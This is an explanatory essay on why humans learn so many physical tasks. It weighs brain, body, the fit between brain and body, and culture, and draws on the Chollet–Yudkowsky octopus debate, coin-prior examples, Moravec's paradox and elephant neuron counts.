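# Human generality as evidence about general intelligence: brain, body and the control of new actuators

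## What the question asks, and why ordinary comparisons cannot answer it

Humans can learn a wider range of physical tasks than any other animal. One person can learn to knap stone (strike flakes off a rock to give it a cutting edge), play the violin and fly an aircraft. Chimpanzees do none of these things, although their arms and hands follow much the same plan as a human's. Neither do elephants, which have larger brains than humans and a trunk they use for lifting, grasping, drinking and much else. "Human generality" refers to this range of learnable tasks, many of which, like flying an aircraft, are too recent for natural selection to have favoured the ability to do them.

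Several candidate explanations are hard to tell apart because human brains only come in human bodies, so a comparison between species changes both at once. People also mean different things when they call humans "better" at operating a body, and some of the disagreement goes away once they say which they mean.

### The terms

In a body-operation task, a controller uses a body or machine to produce a physical result, such as climbing, gripping or steering. The controller may be a brain, a program or a trained network. It sends commands to actuators, such as muscles, motors or grippers, which turn them into movement or force. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a workshop report on neuroscience and AI, add that sensors close the loop. When the controller's actions change the surroundings, sensors return information about the change after a delay. Because of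 this delay, a good controller must predict what its body is about to do instead of only reacting.

Degrees of freedom are the independent ways in which a body or machine can move. An elbow has one, a shoulder has three, and a whole arm from shoulder to wrist has seven. Extra degrees of freedom give a controller more ways to do a task, but also more commands to get right at the same time. The number depends little on size. The pilot of an airliner mainly varies four things (pitch, roll, yaw and thrust), so in this respect an airliner is simpler to command than an arm.

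A general learner can acquire skills in many different settings, including ones it was not selected or designed for. Generality comes in degrees. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts the chess computer Deep Blue, which could not play checkers, with the algorithms behind the Go program AlphaGo, which also worked for chess and Atari games. The supplement also says that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, so "more general" remains an informal ranking.

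### Four explanations of the human lead

One explanation, general cognitive capacity, is that human brains do certain kinds of mental work better than other brains, and that a great many tasks draw on that work. The wiki article *general intelligence* sets this out most fully. In its example, an ancient Greek sees captaining a ship, forging iron, fighting with a spear and fighting with a sword as unrelated skills. Someone who knows a little about the brain can see that all four involve assembling small learned actions into longer tactics and correcting movements in real time. If human brains do those two jobs better than chimpanzee brains, humans will be better at all four crafts without needing a special instinct for any of them. The article acknowledges that the example is hugely oversimplified. All four crafts also need human hands and shoulders, and people learn all four from other people,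 so the example fits rival explanations about as well.

Body design is the most obvious of those rival explanations. Perhaps humans lead because their hands grip precisely and walking leaves their arms free, and a chimpanzee brain would accomplish much more with the same hands and arms.

The match explanation attributes the human lead to the fit between brain and body, rather than to either alone. Brain and body evolved together, so a brain comes with priors about its body, which are assumptions a learner holds before it has any experience of a task. Good priors speed up learning in the body they fit and slow it down in another. Fellous and colleagues hold that embodied systems become efficient and flexible when body and controller evolve together or when engineers design them together. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*,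 deny that humans are general in any meaningful way, arguing that people adapt superbly within the range of tasks that mattered for survival and badly outside it. They rely on Moravec's paradox, the observation that checkers proved easier for computers than walking. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's own explanation that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain encode a billion years of experience of the world. If he is right, a person who walks across a room without thinking relies on an inheritance suited to a particular kind of body.

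The last explanation is accumulated culture. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, link human achievement to huge communities of knowledge made possible by language, above all written language. They conclude that, complex language aside, many other animals share the ingredients of human intelligence. The forum essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate* says chimpanzees have fairly good general and social skills but fall short in the cultural skills of language, imitation and teaching. The game of Go shows how much culture can contribute to a single skill. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, points out that even the most talented person would not be expected to beat a first-dan professional if they had to reinvent the game alone. The cultural explanation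 still depends partly on the brain, because a species needs a certain kind of brain to absorb a culture at all. This is why tests comparing small children with apes matter here.

The explanations do come apart over which tasks humans should lead on.

| Explanation | Where the human lead should be largest | Where it should shrink or vanish |
|---|---|---|
| General cognitive capacity | Tasks that need learning, planning or correction of errors, in any workable body | Tasks that another animal performs by instinct or sheer strength |
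| Body design | Tasks that suit human hands and posture | Tasks that suit another body, and devices that both species can work equally well |
| Match | Tasks that human ancestors did with human bodies | Tasks with unfamiliar actuators |
| Culture | Crafts with a long tradition of teaching and tools | Problems new to everyone, and people whom nobody has taught |

Stone knapping does not help choose between the rows, because it takes both planning and a good grip, it is ancient, and people teach it to each other. Flying does not rule out the match explanation. Although nothing in human ancestry resembles it, engineers shaped the cockpit around human hands, feet and eyes, and reduced the number of things to control to what a person can manage. People also made the violin to fit an arm and a chin. These cases show that humans can learn evolutionarily new tasks, but they leave open how far a human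 would get with an actuator that nobody had first adapted to humans.

### The brain-by-body table

Let P(i, j, t) be how well brain i, in body j, performs task t. For two species and one task, P has four values, but in nature we can observe only the two for which brain and body come from the same species.

Suppose the task is knapping, scored out of 100, and that humans score 90 and chimpanzees 40. These scores, and the ones that fill the missing cells below, are invented only to show the logic.

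| Assumption | Human brain, human body (observed) | Human brain, chimpanzee body (missing) | Chimpanzee brain, human body (missing) | Chimpanzee brain, chimpanzee body (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the brain matters | 90 | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| Only the body matters | 90 | 40 | 90 | 40 |
| The match matters | 90 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The observed scores are the same in all three rows, so even if they were measured without error, they would give no grounds for preferring one row to another.

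It is tempting to ask what share of the 50-point gap belongs to the brain. Write H for human and C for chimpanzee, with the brain first and the body second, and leave out t because the task stays the same. Going from chimpanzee to human by changing the body and then the brain splits the gap like this:

P(H,H) − P(C,C) = [P(C,H) − P(C,C)] + [P(H,H) − P(C,H)]

If only the brain matters, changing the body adds 0 points and changing the brain adds 50; if only the body matters, these figures are reversed. In the match row, whichever change comes first lowers performance by 20 points and whichever comes second raises it by 70, so the question of what share each contributes has no answer. Statisticians measure this dependence with an interaction term, P(H,H) − P(H,C) − P(C,H) + P(C,C), which is 0 in the brain and body rows and 90 in the match row. Calculating it requires both missing cells.

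Adding species makes the gap in the data bigger. With n species, each task has n² cells, one for each pairing of brain and body, but only n of those pairings occur in nature. Adding the elephant as a third species therefore leaves six of the nine cells empty. Adding tasks helps somewhat more, because a pattern across tasks can favour one explanation, though only indirectly. For instance, a large human lead on a task where the two bodies hardly differ would count against body design as the explanation. Filling an empty cell takes an experiment that puts a brain, or some other controller, in charge of a body it did not develop with.

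Culture further complicates the comparison, because the people tested grew up among teachers and tools and the chimpanzees usually did not. Counting upbringing as a third factor turns the four cells into eight, only two of which are filled. Researchers can at least partly address this problem by testing people who have had no lessons in a task and apes raised by humans.

The same gap weakens one popular argument for the importance of bodies. Fellous and colleagues note that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and they hypothesise that embodiment is necessary (though perhaps not sufficient) for general intelligence. Mitchell lists "intelligence is all in the brain" among the fallacies of AI research, and cites evidence that the neural structures behind thought are richly linked to those behind sensing and movement. Both observations come from brains in their own bodies,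 so they fit equally well with the idea that intelligence needs a body and the idea that evolution could not produce a brain without one.

### Even the observed scores are hard to interpret

Comparative psychologists have argued for decades over whether scores like the 90 and 40 in this example can be taken at face value. In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed the null hypothesis that nonhuman vertebrates do not differ in intelligence. According to *Arthropod Intelligence?*, he reasoned that when one species solves a problem and another fails, the cause may be a difference in intelligence or an unrelated difference, such as in senses or motivation. He called these other causes contextual variables.

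Critics attacked Macphail's hypothesis heavily, and some later findings count against it. For example, nonhuman primates solve visual sorting tasks faster when a rule about a single feature is enough, but pigeons do not. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, partly agree with Macphail. They find no differences of kind among nonhuman vertebrates but think that species differ in degree. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* raises the possibility that the hypothesis cannot be refuted, because no experimenter can be certain that the test conditions suit every species. The hypothesis excludes humans, so it gives no reason to doubt that humans outperform chimpanzees, but the worry about test conditions applies to that comparison too.

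Experimenters' two standard remedies are to give every species the same task or to adapt the task to each species. The review *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* judges these equally problematic, because the same apparatus may suit one animal better than another, and even a small adaptation can change how an animal understands the task. The editorial *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* advises researchers to rule out differences in perception, motor skills and motivation before they conclude that species differ in cognition. This advice is sensible for a memory test, but in a body-operation task, ruling out differences in motor skill would remove what the task is meant to measure.

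### Four senses of "superior"

Suppose someone connected a human brain to an elephant's trunk. The human might take longer than a calf to learn to pick up a peanut and might never match an adult elephant's touch, yet might use the trunk to tie knots and solder circuits. Whether the human brain is the better controller depends on what "better" means. It could mean speed of learning, which is how much practice the controller needs to reach a given level. It could mean final skill, the level at which practice stops helping. It could also mean choice of what to do with the body, where the better controller finds more, or more valuable, uses for the same actuators.

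The remaining sense is the ability to build a machine instead. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that a peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale swims miles below the surface, and that humans have flown faster and dived deeper inside metal shells they designed. These feats are impressive evidence of engineering ability, but no evidence that a human brain could control a falcon's wings.

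Much of the public argument about human generality conflates these senses. *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, an article in The Decoder, reports on a December 2025 dispute between LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of Goldfeder's co-authors, called human generality an illusion and pointed to how badly people play chess compared with machines. Hassabis replied that it is amazing that humans, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess at all, and 747s too. Both claims can be true, because LeCun was talking about final skill and Hassabis mostly about invention.

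Hassabis holds that brains could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The limits on time seem especially important for operating a body, because a learner that needs ten seconds to work out how to stop a fall will hit the ground first.

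### Direct and indirect control

A controller can operate an actuator directly, by issuing the moment-to-moment commands itself, or indirectly, by designing, programming or training another controller to operate it. A pilot flying by hand and a person steering a robot from a distance both use direct control, while the engineer who wrote the autopilot used indirect control.

MIRI considers a thought experiment about a human brain in an octopus's body. The brain's motor areas may be too specialised to control eight arms. Even so, MIRI expects that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot by deliberate effort, much as they learn to drive cars, or could use machine learning to produce a controller for the arms. It reports no experiment testing this.

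The two routes provide different evidence. Someone at a console still works through their own hands, which evolution did match to their brain, and the console's designer has usually reduced the degrees of freedom already. Success therefore shows that a human can operate the robot through the console, but it is weaker evidence that a human could control eight arms without that help. With a trained controller, the network fills the cell in the brain-by-body table, and the human's achievement is having produced the network. Indirect control also differs from building a machine instead, because it keeps the body as it is and replaces only the controller.

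The answer matters for AI because an AI system did not evolve with a body. If general capacity explains the human lead, a strong enough learner might fairly quickly come to control robot arms, vehicles or factory equipment that it was not built for. If the match between brain and body explains it, each new machine may require long training, at least if the AI controls it directly. An AI that could write or train controllers might avoid that limit.

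## Thought experiments and theoretical arguments

The octopus thought experiment comes from *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, a 2017 essay by François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras. The essay argues against the idea that an AI slightly better than humans at solving problems could rapidly improve itself and leave them far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, wrote MIRI's passage-by-passage reply. Much of their disagreement arises because Chollet was asking whether a human brain could control a strange body, while Yudkowsky mostly cared about what an intelligent system could get done.

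### Chollet's octopus

Chollet, as quoted in MIRI's reply, denies that general intelligence exists. He argues that every intelligent system we know of is specialised: Go programs for playing Go, octopuses for being octopuses and humans for being human. He asks whether a newly made human brain, placed in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, would learn to use its eight limbs or survive more than a few days. He doesn't answer, but his reasons suggest that it would not. A human brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head, including a reflex that keeps the view steady as the head turns. Chollet thinks a brain needs these expectations before it can begin to control the human body. He concludes that improving a brain on its own achieves little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not speed up a whole factory.

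This is a strong form of the match explanation, but the thought experiment combines several difficulties. Surviving for a few days is a harsh test, because a newborn human in a human body would also fail it without someone to feed them. Human babies take about a year to walk, so a fairer version would give the brain a year or more of care. It is also unclear what the transplant includes. Octopuses have much of their nervous system in their arms, and a human brain that could rely on those local circuits would have an easier job than one that had to control every muscle itself. The brain might well fail even under these easier conditions, but the failure would at least be evidence about learning.

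Chollet also points to feral children, who he says could no longer acquire language after growing up without human company. Yudkowsky answers that if something is always present during development, natural selection doesn't favor a brain that can manage without it. Human visual cortex, for instance, develops poorly without visual input, but he thinks people could have evolved to do without it if their ancestors had often grown up in the dark.

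This reasoning supports Chollet more than Yudkowsky acknowledges. Every human brain has developed in a human body, so by the same logic we should expect the brain to take that body for granted. But it can only do so to a limited extent, because a child's limbs get longer and heavier for well over a decade, and a brain with one fixed set of muscle commands would lose control of the body as it grew.

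### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Chollet supports his claim about specialisation with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. For example, three coin flips can come out in eight ways. Someone who has seen two heads and has to guess the third flip is choosing between HHH and HHT. If all eight sequences count equally, either guess is right half the time. The same is true whatever the first two flips were, and however long the sequence is, so learning from earlier flips never improves the guess.

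Yudkowsky accepts the mathematics but denies that it matters here, because it depends on treating every sequence as equally likely. Someone who did that would see a thousand heads in a row and still put the chance of tails at 50%. The real world has regularities, and a method that relies on them can do well on a very wide range of problems. Yudkowsky gives the example of people walking on the Moon, where experience from Earth is still a good guide even though no human ancestor went there. Bodies also have regularities, since pushing harder usually moves a limb further and a command that worked a second ago will probably work again.

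Chollet is still right that a learner needs some experience to get from broad assumptions to a particular body. Yudkowsky grants this but adds that the amount needed could be three days or three decades. The theorem can't settle which, because it is equally consistent with a brain that masters an octopus's body in a week and one that never does.

### The coin example: narrow or merely biased

Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement, might be specialised. It might be narrow, meaning it cannot learn to control a different body at all, or it might only be biased, meaning it starts with expectations that enough practice can overturn. He illustrates the difference with rules for predicting flips of a coin whose chance of landing heads is unknown.

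Laplace's rule of succession starts from the assumption that every chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, it gives the probability of heads on the next flip as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

With no flips this is 1/2, and after four heads and no tails it is 5/6.

A learner that follows this rule but starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails will first predict 73/100, or 0.73. If the coin's true rate of heads is 0.07, 1,000 typical flips give 70 heads and 930 tails, so the prediction becomes (72 + 70 + 1) / (98 + 1,000 + 2) = 143/1,100 = 0.13. After 10,000 typical flips it is 773/10,100, or about 0.077.

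In the comparison with brains, 0.73 stands for the human body, 0.07 for the new one, and the flips for practice.

| Learner | At the start | After 100 flips | After 1,000 | After 10,000 | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | Motor cortex that can only ever run a human body |
| Starts with 72 heads and 26 tails | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.077 | Motor cortex with a prior for the human body that practice can outweigh |
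| Starts with no history | 0.50 | 0.078 | 0.071 | 0.070 | A learner with no expectations about which body it will have |

Yudkowsky suggests that the biased learner could get to 0.07 after another thousand flips. That is a little generous, since its prediction at that point is still nearly twice the true rate. After n typical flips, its prediction is too high by 66/(100 + n), so it needs 6,500 flips to come within 0.01. The learner with no history needs only 84. (Real flips would add some luck to both figures.)

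The prior helps when it fits. If the true rate is 0.73, the biased learner starts with the right estimate, while the learner with no history starts at 0.50. Yudkowsky thinks this advantage is small unless the first few flips matter a lot for survival. Early attempts often matter that much for an animal learning to use its body, because one that cannot stand or swim soon enough may not live to get more practice. This is a good reason to expect evolution to build in strong priors, even if they would hinder learning in a different body.

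"Narrow" and "biased" are also harder to tell apart than the table suggests. Suppose the learner's built-in history were equivalent to about 100,000 flips, still at a rate of 0.73. It would predict 0.72 after 1,000 flips and 0.67 after 10,000. It is learning in principle, but over a short life it would look much like the fixed rule.

The coin example also leaves out much of what makes bodies difficult to control. Laplace's rule predicts the next flip only from how often heads has come up. If heads and tails strictly alternate, its estimate stays close to 1/2 forever, although a person spots the pattern at once. Similarly, a brain might have no bias towards human limbs and still be unable to represent how a bend travels along a boneless arm, however much it practised. Yudkowsky calls it an empirical question which kind of learner motor cortex is, and experiments on animals have measured some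 of its limits.

### Consoles and trained controllers

Yudkowsky can leave that question open because his argument doesn't depend on a flexible motor cortex. In his view, even if the motor cortex weren't flexible enough, people could still use a trained controller or a console for an octopus-like robot, and the trained controller is the closest parallel to what a self-improving AI would do.

How well the console would work probably depends on how quickly the robot has to act. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a blog post, compares the brain to an expensive gaming computer locked so that it only runs Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. A girl who needs a calculator for her homework builds one out of blocks, but it only does a couple of operations per second, however fast the computer is. The post suggests that brains may be so specialized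 for things like swinging through trees that they need a similar workaround to play chess.

This is only an analogy, but it shows how a brain built for old tasks could learn new ones and still be bad at them. Someone who had to reason out every movement of eight arms could probably pick up a stone from the sea floor but would have much more trouble catching a fish. Practice may reduce this problem, as it does for drivers, who soon stop thinking about the pedals. But a car has few controls, and it's unclear whether anyone could ever learn to move eight flexible arms without thinking about them. People learning to use added limbs provide some evidence on this.

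The speed of human thought doesn't matter during a task if a trained controller does the reacting. Yudkowsky imagines a system called "MotorCortex Zero", named after AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go in three days by playing against itself. After three days of practice on randomly generated bodies, the imagined system could quickly learn to control any body of that general kind. Robotics researchers have since trained real controllers on many bodies.

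Chollet could fairly object that a trained controller doesn't show that a human brain can run an octopus's body. Yudkowsky's answer is, roughly, that it doesn't need to. If an AI takes three days to learn to use an octopus's body, he sees no reason why the delay should matter. He accepts that the learner needs experience, as long as it ends up able to use the arms. This is a reasonable view for someone who wants to know what an AI could do with factory equipment, but it doesn't help explain why humans outperform chimpanzees.

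### Falcons, whales and aircraft

Humans can outfly falcons and outdive whales, although natural selection never favoured our ancestors for flying or for diving to the ocean floor. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* therefore credits this success to the versatility of human minds rather than to special instincts.

Imagine two species equally good at engineering, one that can learn to control any set of limbs directly and one that can only use its own hands. Both would build aircraft and submarines and fit them with levers and buttons. So the fact that humans have built such machines hardly helps us tell which species we resemble.

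Diving is especially weak evidence, because a crewed capsule can sink to the sea floor under its own weight and come back up by dropping ballast, so it can dive deeper than a whale with hardly any steering. Piloting is somewhat better evidence. The first aeroplanes had no autopilots, so people had to learn to keep them in the air by hand, even though an aeroplane responds to commands quite differently from an arm or a leg. This shows that people can learn new relations between their actions and the results, but it shows this only for a handful of controls, each made for a hand or a foot.

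The supplement has a more useful idea about what makes some learners more general than others. In its example, Alice moves to a new town and memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can get anywhere in town and work out how to avoid traffic.

Controlling a body could work similarly. A controller that has memorised movements will do well in the body it practised with, but one that has learned how its limbs respond to commands can plan movements it has never made, and might need less practice when a limb changes. If human motor learning resembles Beth's more than chimpanzee motor learning does, humans would have an advantage in direct control. The supplement's examples of flying and diving don't show whether it does.

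### Old skills and new ones

Moravec's explanation of why checkers was easier for computers than walking suggests that the human advantage should vary between skills. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks Moravec was partly right but that a skill's age is not a sufficient explanation, since basic communication is old too and computers are much better than people at exchanging information. Erdil proposes that evolution optimises a skill heavily only if the skill is old and matters a great deal for survival or reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication mostly fails the second, because being good at it is not much use if the rest of your species is bad at it. The general reasoning that sets humans apart from chimpanzees is too recent to have been heavily optimised.

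Erdil also argues that evolution could not have passed on the strengths of the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells, because the genome is too small to list them. He estimates that the human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Recording their strengths at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, while the genome holds only hundreds of megabytes. The genome therefore has to specify things like the brain's layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts, and the rest is learned during life.

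This makes it unlikely that humans are born with complete instructions for running a human body. But it is weaker evidence against a narrow motor cortex, because a short set of wiring rules might be enough to restrict which movements a brain can learn to combine.

Erdil's argument is mainly about which jobs AI will automate first, but it also has an implication for comparisons between species. The ancestors of chimpanzees, elephants and falcons have depended on seeing and moving for as long as ours have, so we should not expect humans to be much better at climbing, balancing or reaching. Humans should have a large lead in skills too new for natural selection to have refined in any species, such as flying an aircraft or playing the violin.

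He suggests a rough way to tell how heavily optimised a skill is, based on how far the best people are ahead of the median person, given equal training. One mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another for genetic reasons, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as someone else's. By this test, walking looks heavily optimised and playing the violin does not, since most healthy adults walk about equally well.

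Erdil calls his account speculative. It also assumes limb control had plenty of room for improvement. If evolution produced a nearly ideal way to control a limb early on, the hundreds of millions of years after that would have added little.

A more basic objection is that Moravec's paradox might not be true. According to *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay in the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, nobody has ever tested it. A test would compare how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for AI, but the result would depend on which tasks were sampled. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each combination of easy and hard. Across all 400, how hard a task is for people does not predict how hard it is for AI. But researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, like tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, like predicting stock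 prices. If those 200 are left out, every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other, so the paradox appears to hold because of how the tasks were selected.

The choice of examples can also skew comparisons between species. People talk about violin playing and falcon dives because they are striking, and ignore the many things that humans and other animals do about equally well. Testing whether humans outperform other animals only at new skills would require choosing the tasks before knowing which species does better at them.

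The essay also casts doubt on the evolutionary story. Reasoning may be new, but perhaps it cannot exist separately from the much older abilities it builds on. This seems plausible for tasks that involve a body. Someone working out how to use a lever may rely on the same sense of weight and force that an ape has. The task would then draw on both old and new abilities, and no clear prediction about it would follow from Erdil's argument.

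I find the essay's other main example, computer vision, less convincing. People cited it as a case of Moravec's paradox until deep learning brought a breakthrough around 2012. This is a good reason not to assume that a hard problem will stay hard.

But machines could do arithmetic in the 1950s and didn't match people at identifying objects in photographs until the 2010s, which is the order Erdil would expect.

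### The dispute over elephants

In a published chat about AI forecasting, Paul Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky argued over whether humans are mostly scaled-up apes. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the main difference between chimpanzees and humans is brain size, or the number of neurons. Yudkowsky asked him why, in that case, elephants aren't general intelligences, since their brains are larger than ours. Christiano answered that elephants have big brains mostly to operate big bodies, and that he had never claimed every big brain must be generally intelligent.

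His answer is incomplete, because a big body does not have many more degrees of freedom than a small one. Carl Shulman, another researcher, gave a better version in a follow-up conversation, *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. Almost all of an elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, a region that seems to do a lot of fine motor control, and Shulman thinks they are probably there to control the trunk.

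Yudkowsky is not satisfied with brain size as an explanation. An elephant has an enormous head, and extra brain tissue would use a smaller share of its energy than of a human's. If more brain tissue were enough, elephants or large dinosaurs should have become highly intelligent long before humans did. He concludes that our ancestors had better algorithms (ways of processing information), which made extra brain tissue worth having. Christiano replies that evolution leaves many easy improvements unmade. Birds, for example, do more than primates with less energy. He thinks elephants might well have become much smarter within 100 million years if primates hadn't done so first.

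Ajeya Cotra, who also works on AI forecasting, noticed that Yudkowsky's argument was about the whole period between dinosaurs and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his argument did not require a major innovation after the human and chimpanzee lines split. If chimpanzees share most of the algorithms that matter, then they must fail to knap stone or play the violin for some other reason, such as brain size, hands or culture.

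Shulman considers whether intelligence is less useful to an animal without hands. He puts the correlation between IQ and job success at 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, and at about 0.2 for simple, repetitive manual work. If the correlation between intelligence and success were only 0.1 or 0.05 for an elephant, he reasons, the evolutionary benefit of being smarter would be 4 to 10 times smaller than for a human.

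But elephants also weigh about 40 times as much as humans. Energy use rises with roughly the 3/4 power of body mass, and 40 to the power of 3/4 is about 16, so a given amount of extra brain would use about one-sixteenth as large a share of an elephant's energy as of a human's. On these numbers, the share of energy falls by more than the benefit, and elephants should still have become smarter. Shulman's figures for animals are guesses, and he says that such explanations are not fully satisfying. An elephant's trunk is also much more useful than having nothing to grasp with, which makes it harder to explain why elephants didn't become smarter.

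Still, if hands do make intelligence more valuable, the brain and body explanations could both be right about different things. Human ancestors may have evolved such capable brains because they had hands, and people today may be able to learn to fly aircraft because they have those brains. An experiment that gave a chimpanzee brain control of human hands would then find little improvement, even though hands had led to the evolution of human brains.

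### Is there one scale of intelligence?

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that there is no line elephants would have to cross to count as general intelligences, and no single scale on which to draw one. The paper treats intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and calls it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are a huge number of both, and no neutral way to sort them into types or decide how much each type should count.

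Whether a human or an elephant scores higher overall can depend on how the tasks are weighted. In an invented example, a human gets 80 for working an unfamiliar machine and 20 for controlling a trunk, and an elephant gets 10 and 90. If the tasks count equally, both average 50. The human wins 56 to 42 if the machine counts for 60% of the total, and the elephant wins 58 to 44 if the trunk does.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that humans can achieve their goals only in a very limited range of places, and that nearly all our plans would fail in places such as the deep sea or the middle of the sky. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the same two places to show how general humans are. Both are right, because Chilson and Schwitzgebel are thinking of a person who suddenly finds themselves there, while the supplement is about people who have had time to build a vessel. Anyone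 who says that humans are or aren't general needs to say whether they are counting what people can do with the vessels they build.

We can compare learners without a single scale. If one learner does at least as well as another in every environment we care about, and better in some, it comes out ahead however we weight those environments. Yudkowsky's coin rules come close to this. Laplace's rule does nearly as well as the fixed rule when the true rate is 0.73, and far better at most other rates. A human can also spot repeating patterns. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method too demanding for any real computer, goes further and can learn any sequence that a short program could generate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure.

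Humans and elephants probably can't be ranked this way as controllers, since each is likely to be better at controlling its own body. So the claim that humans are more general controllers has to be more specific. It could mean that they can become usefully skilled with more kinds of actuators, or that they need less practice with a new one.

### What theory leaves to observation

These arguments don't establish how strong the human brain's expectations about its body are, but learning curves could. With a new actuator, a narrow brain would not improve however long it practised. A biased brain would keep improving, but slowly, while a brain that could not represent some important pattern would improve at first and then get stuck. Short experiments may not distinguish these cases. The learner with a built-in history of 100,000 flips moved only from 0.73 to 0.72 in its first 1,000, so a week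 without progress on a new limb would not show that progress is impossible.

Testing Erdil's argument requires a different comparison, between humans and other animals on old tasks such as climbing as well as on new ones. A test of the argument about consoles would have people operate the same machine both through a few simple controls and with separate control of every joint. If they do well only with the simple controls, much of their success is due to the console's design.

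## Comparative anatomy: brains, nerves and hands

An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but only about a third as many in its cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer involved in perception, planning and voluntary movement. How elephants compare with humans therefore depends heavily on which part of the brain one counts. Hands further complicate comparisons between species, because humans, chimpanzees and monkeys differ both in how they can hold things and in how their brains are built.

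### Neuron counts

Most of the figures below, in billions, come from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues.

| Species | Whole brain | Cerebral cortex | Cerebellum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 | 16.3 | about 69 (by subtraction) |
| Chimpanzee | about 28 (estimate) | 6 to 8 (estimates) | roughly 20 (difference between estimates) |
| African elephant | 257 | 5.6 | 251 |

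Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted the elephant's neurons in *The elephant brain in numbers* and compared them with human averages and with an estimate of 8 billion for the chimpanzee cortex. Herculano-Houzel puts the chimpanzee cortex at six to seven billion in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region, the Hallmark of the Human Brain*. The chimpanzee's whole-brain estimate comes from the review *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*. The human cerebellum figure is the 86 billion total minus the neurons in the cortex and the 0.7 billion in the rest of the brain.

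Herculano-Houzel's counting method, the isotropic fractionator, turns brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei. Researchers break up a preserved piece of brain in a detergent solution, which destroys the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei whole, as *All brains are made of this* explains. They then count the nuclei in small samples and scale up. If a thousandth of a millilitre of a 200-millilitre suspension contains 50 nuclei, the whole suspension contains about 10 million. A stain that marks neurons shows what fraction of the nuclei belong to them.

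The method seems reliable. Miller, Balaram and colleagues (*Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, 2014) got similar results when they used two versions of it on one side of a chimpanzee's visual cortex and counted cells in thin slices from the other side.

A bigger problem is that researchers have counted the neurons in few brains. The elephant figure comes from one adult male. The team counted the neurons in the right half of his brain and doubled the total. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of the human cortex, with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons and a twofold or greater spread between individuals in each. Even the lowest average is nearly twice the elephant's count, so humans probably have more cortical neurons than elephants. Chimpanzees may not have more than elephants, since an older estimate gave the elephant cortex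 7 to 8 billion neurons, about the same as the chimpanzee's.

The total and cortical neuron counts rank the species differently because, as Shulman noted, nearly all of the elephant's neurons (97.5%) are in its cerebellum. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, but the elephant has 45. Its smaller relatives have about 66% of their neurons in the cerebellum, according to *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians*, so the elephant did not simply inherit this arrangement. Like Shulman, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suspect that the extra neurons help to control the trunk. The elephant's cortex weighs twice as much as a human's, but its neurons are much larger and further apart.

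Before this count, Herculano-Houzel had proposed that cognitive ability depends on the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together. By that measure, elephants rank above humans, with 256 billion neurons to our 85 billion. She and her colleagues now favour the cortical count alone. She had correctly predicted that the elephant's cortex would have far fewer neurons than ours, which counts in favour of this view. But they dropped the cerebellum after the combined count gave the wrong answer, which is a reason for caution, especially as the cerebellum exchanges information with parts of the cortex involved in planning.

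A large cortex could also explain the human lead in more than one way. The cortex contains the areas that control the hands, so extra cortical neurons could improve reasoning, hand control or both.

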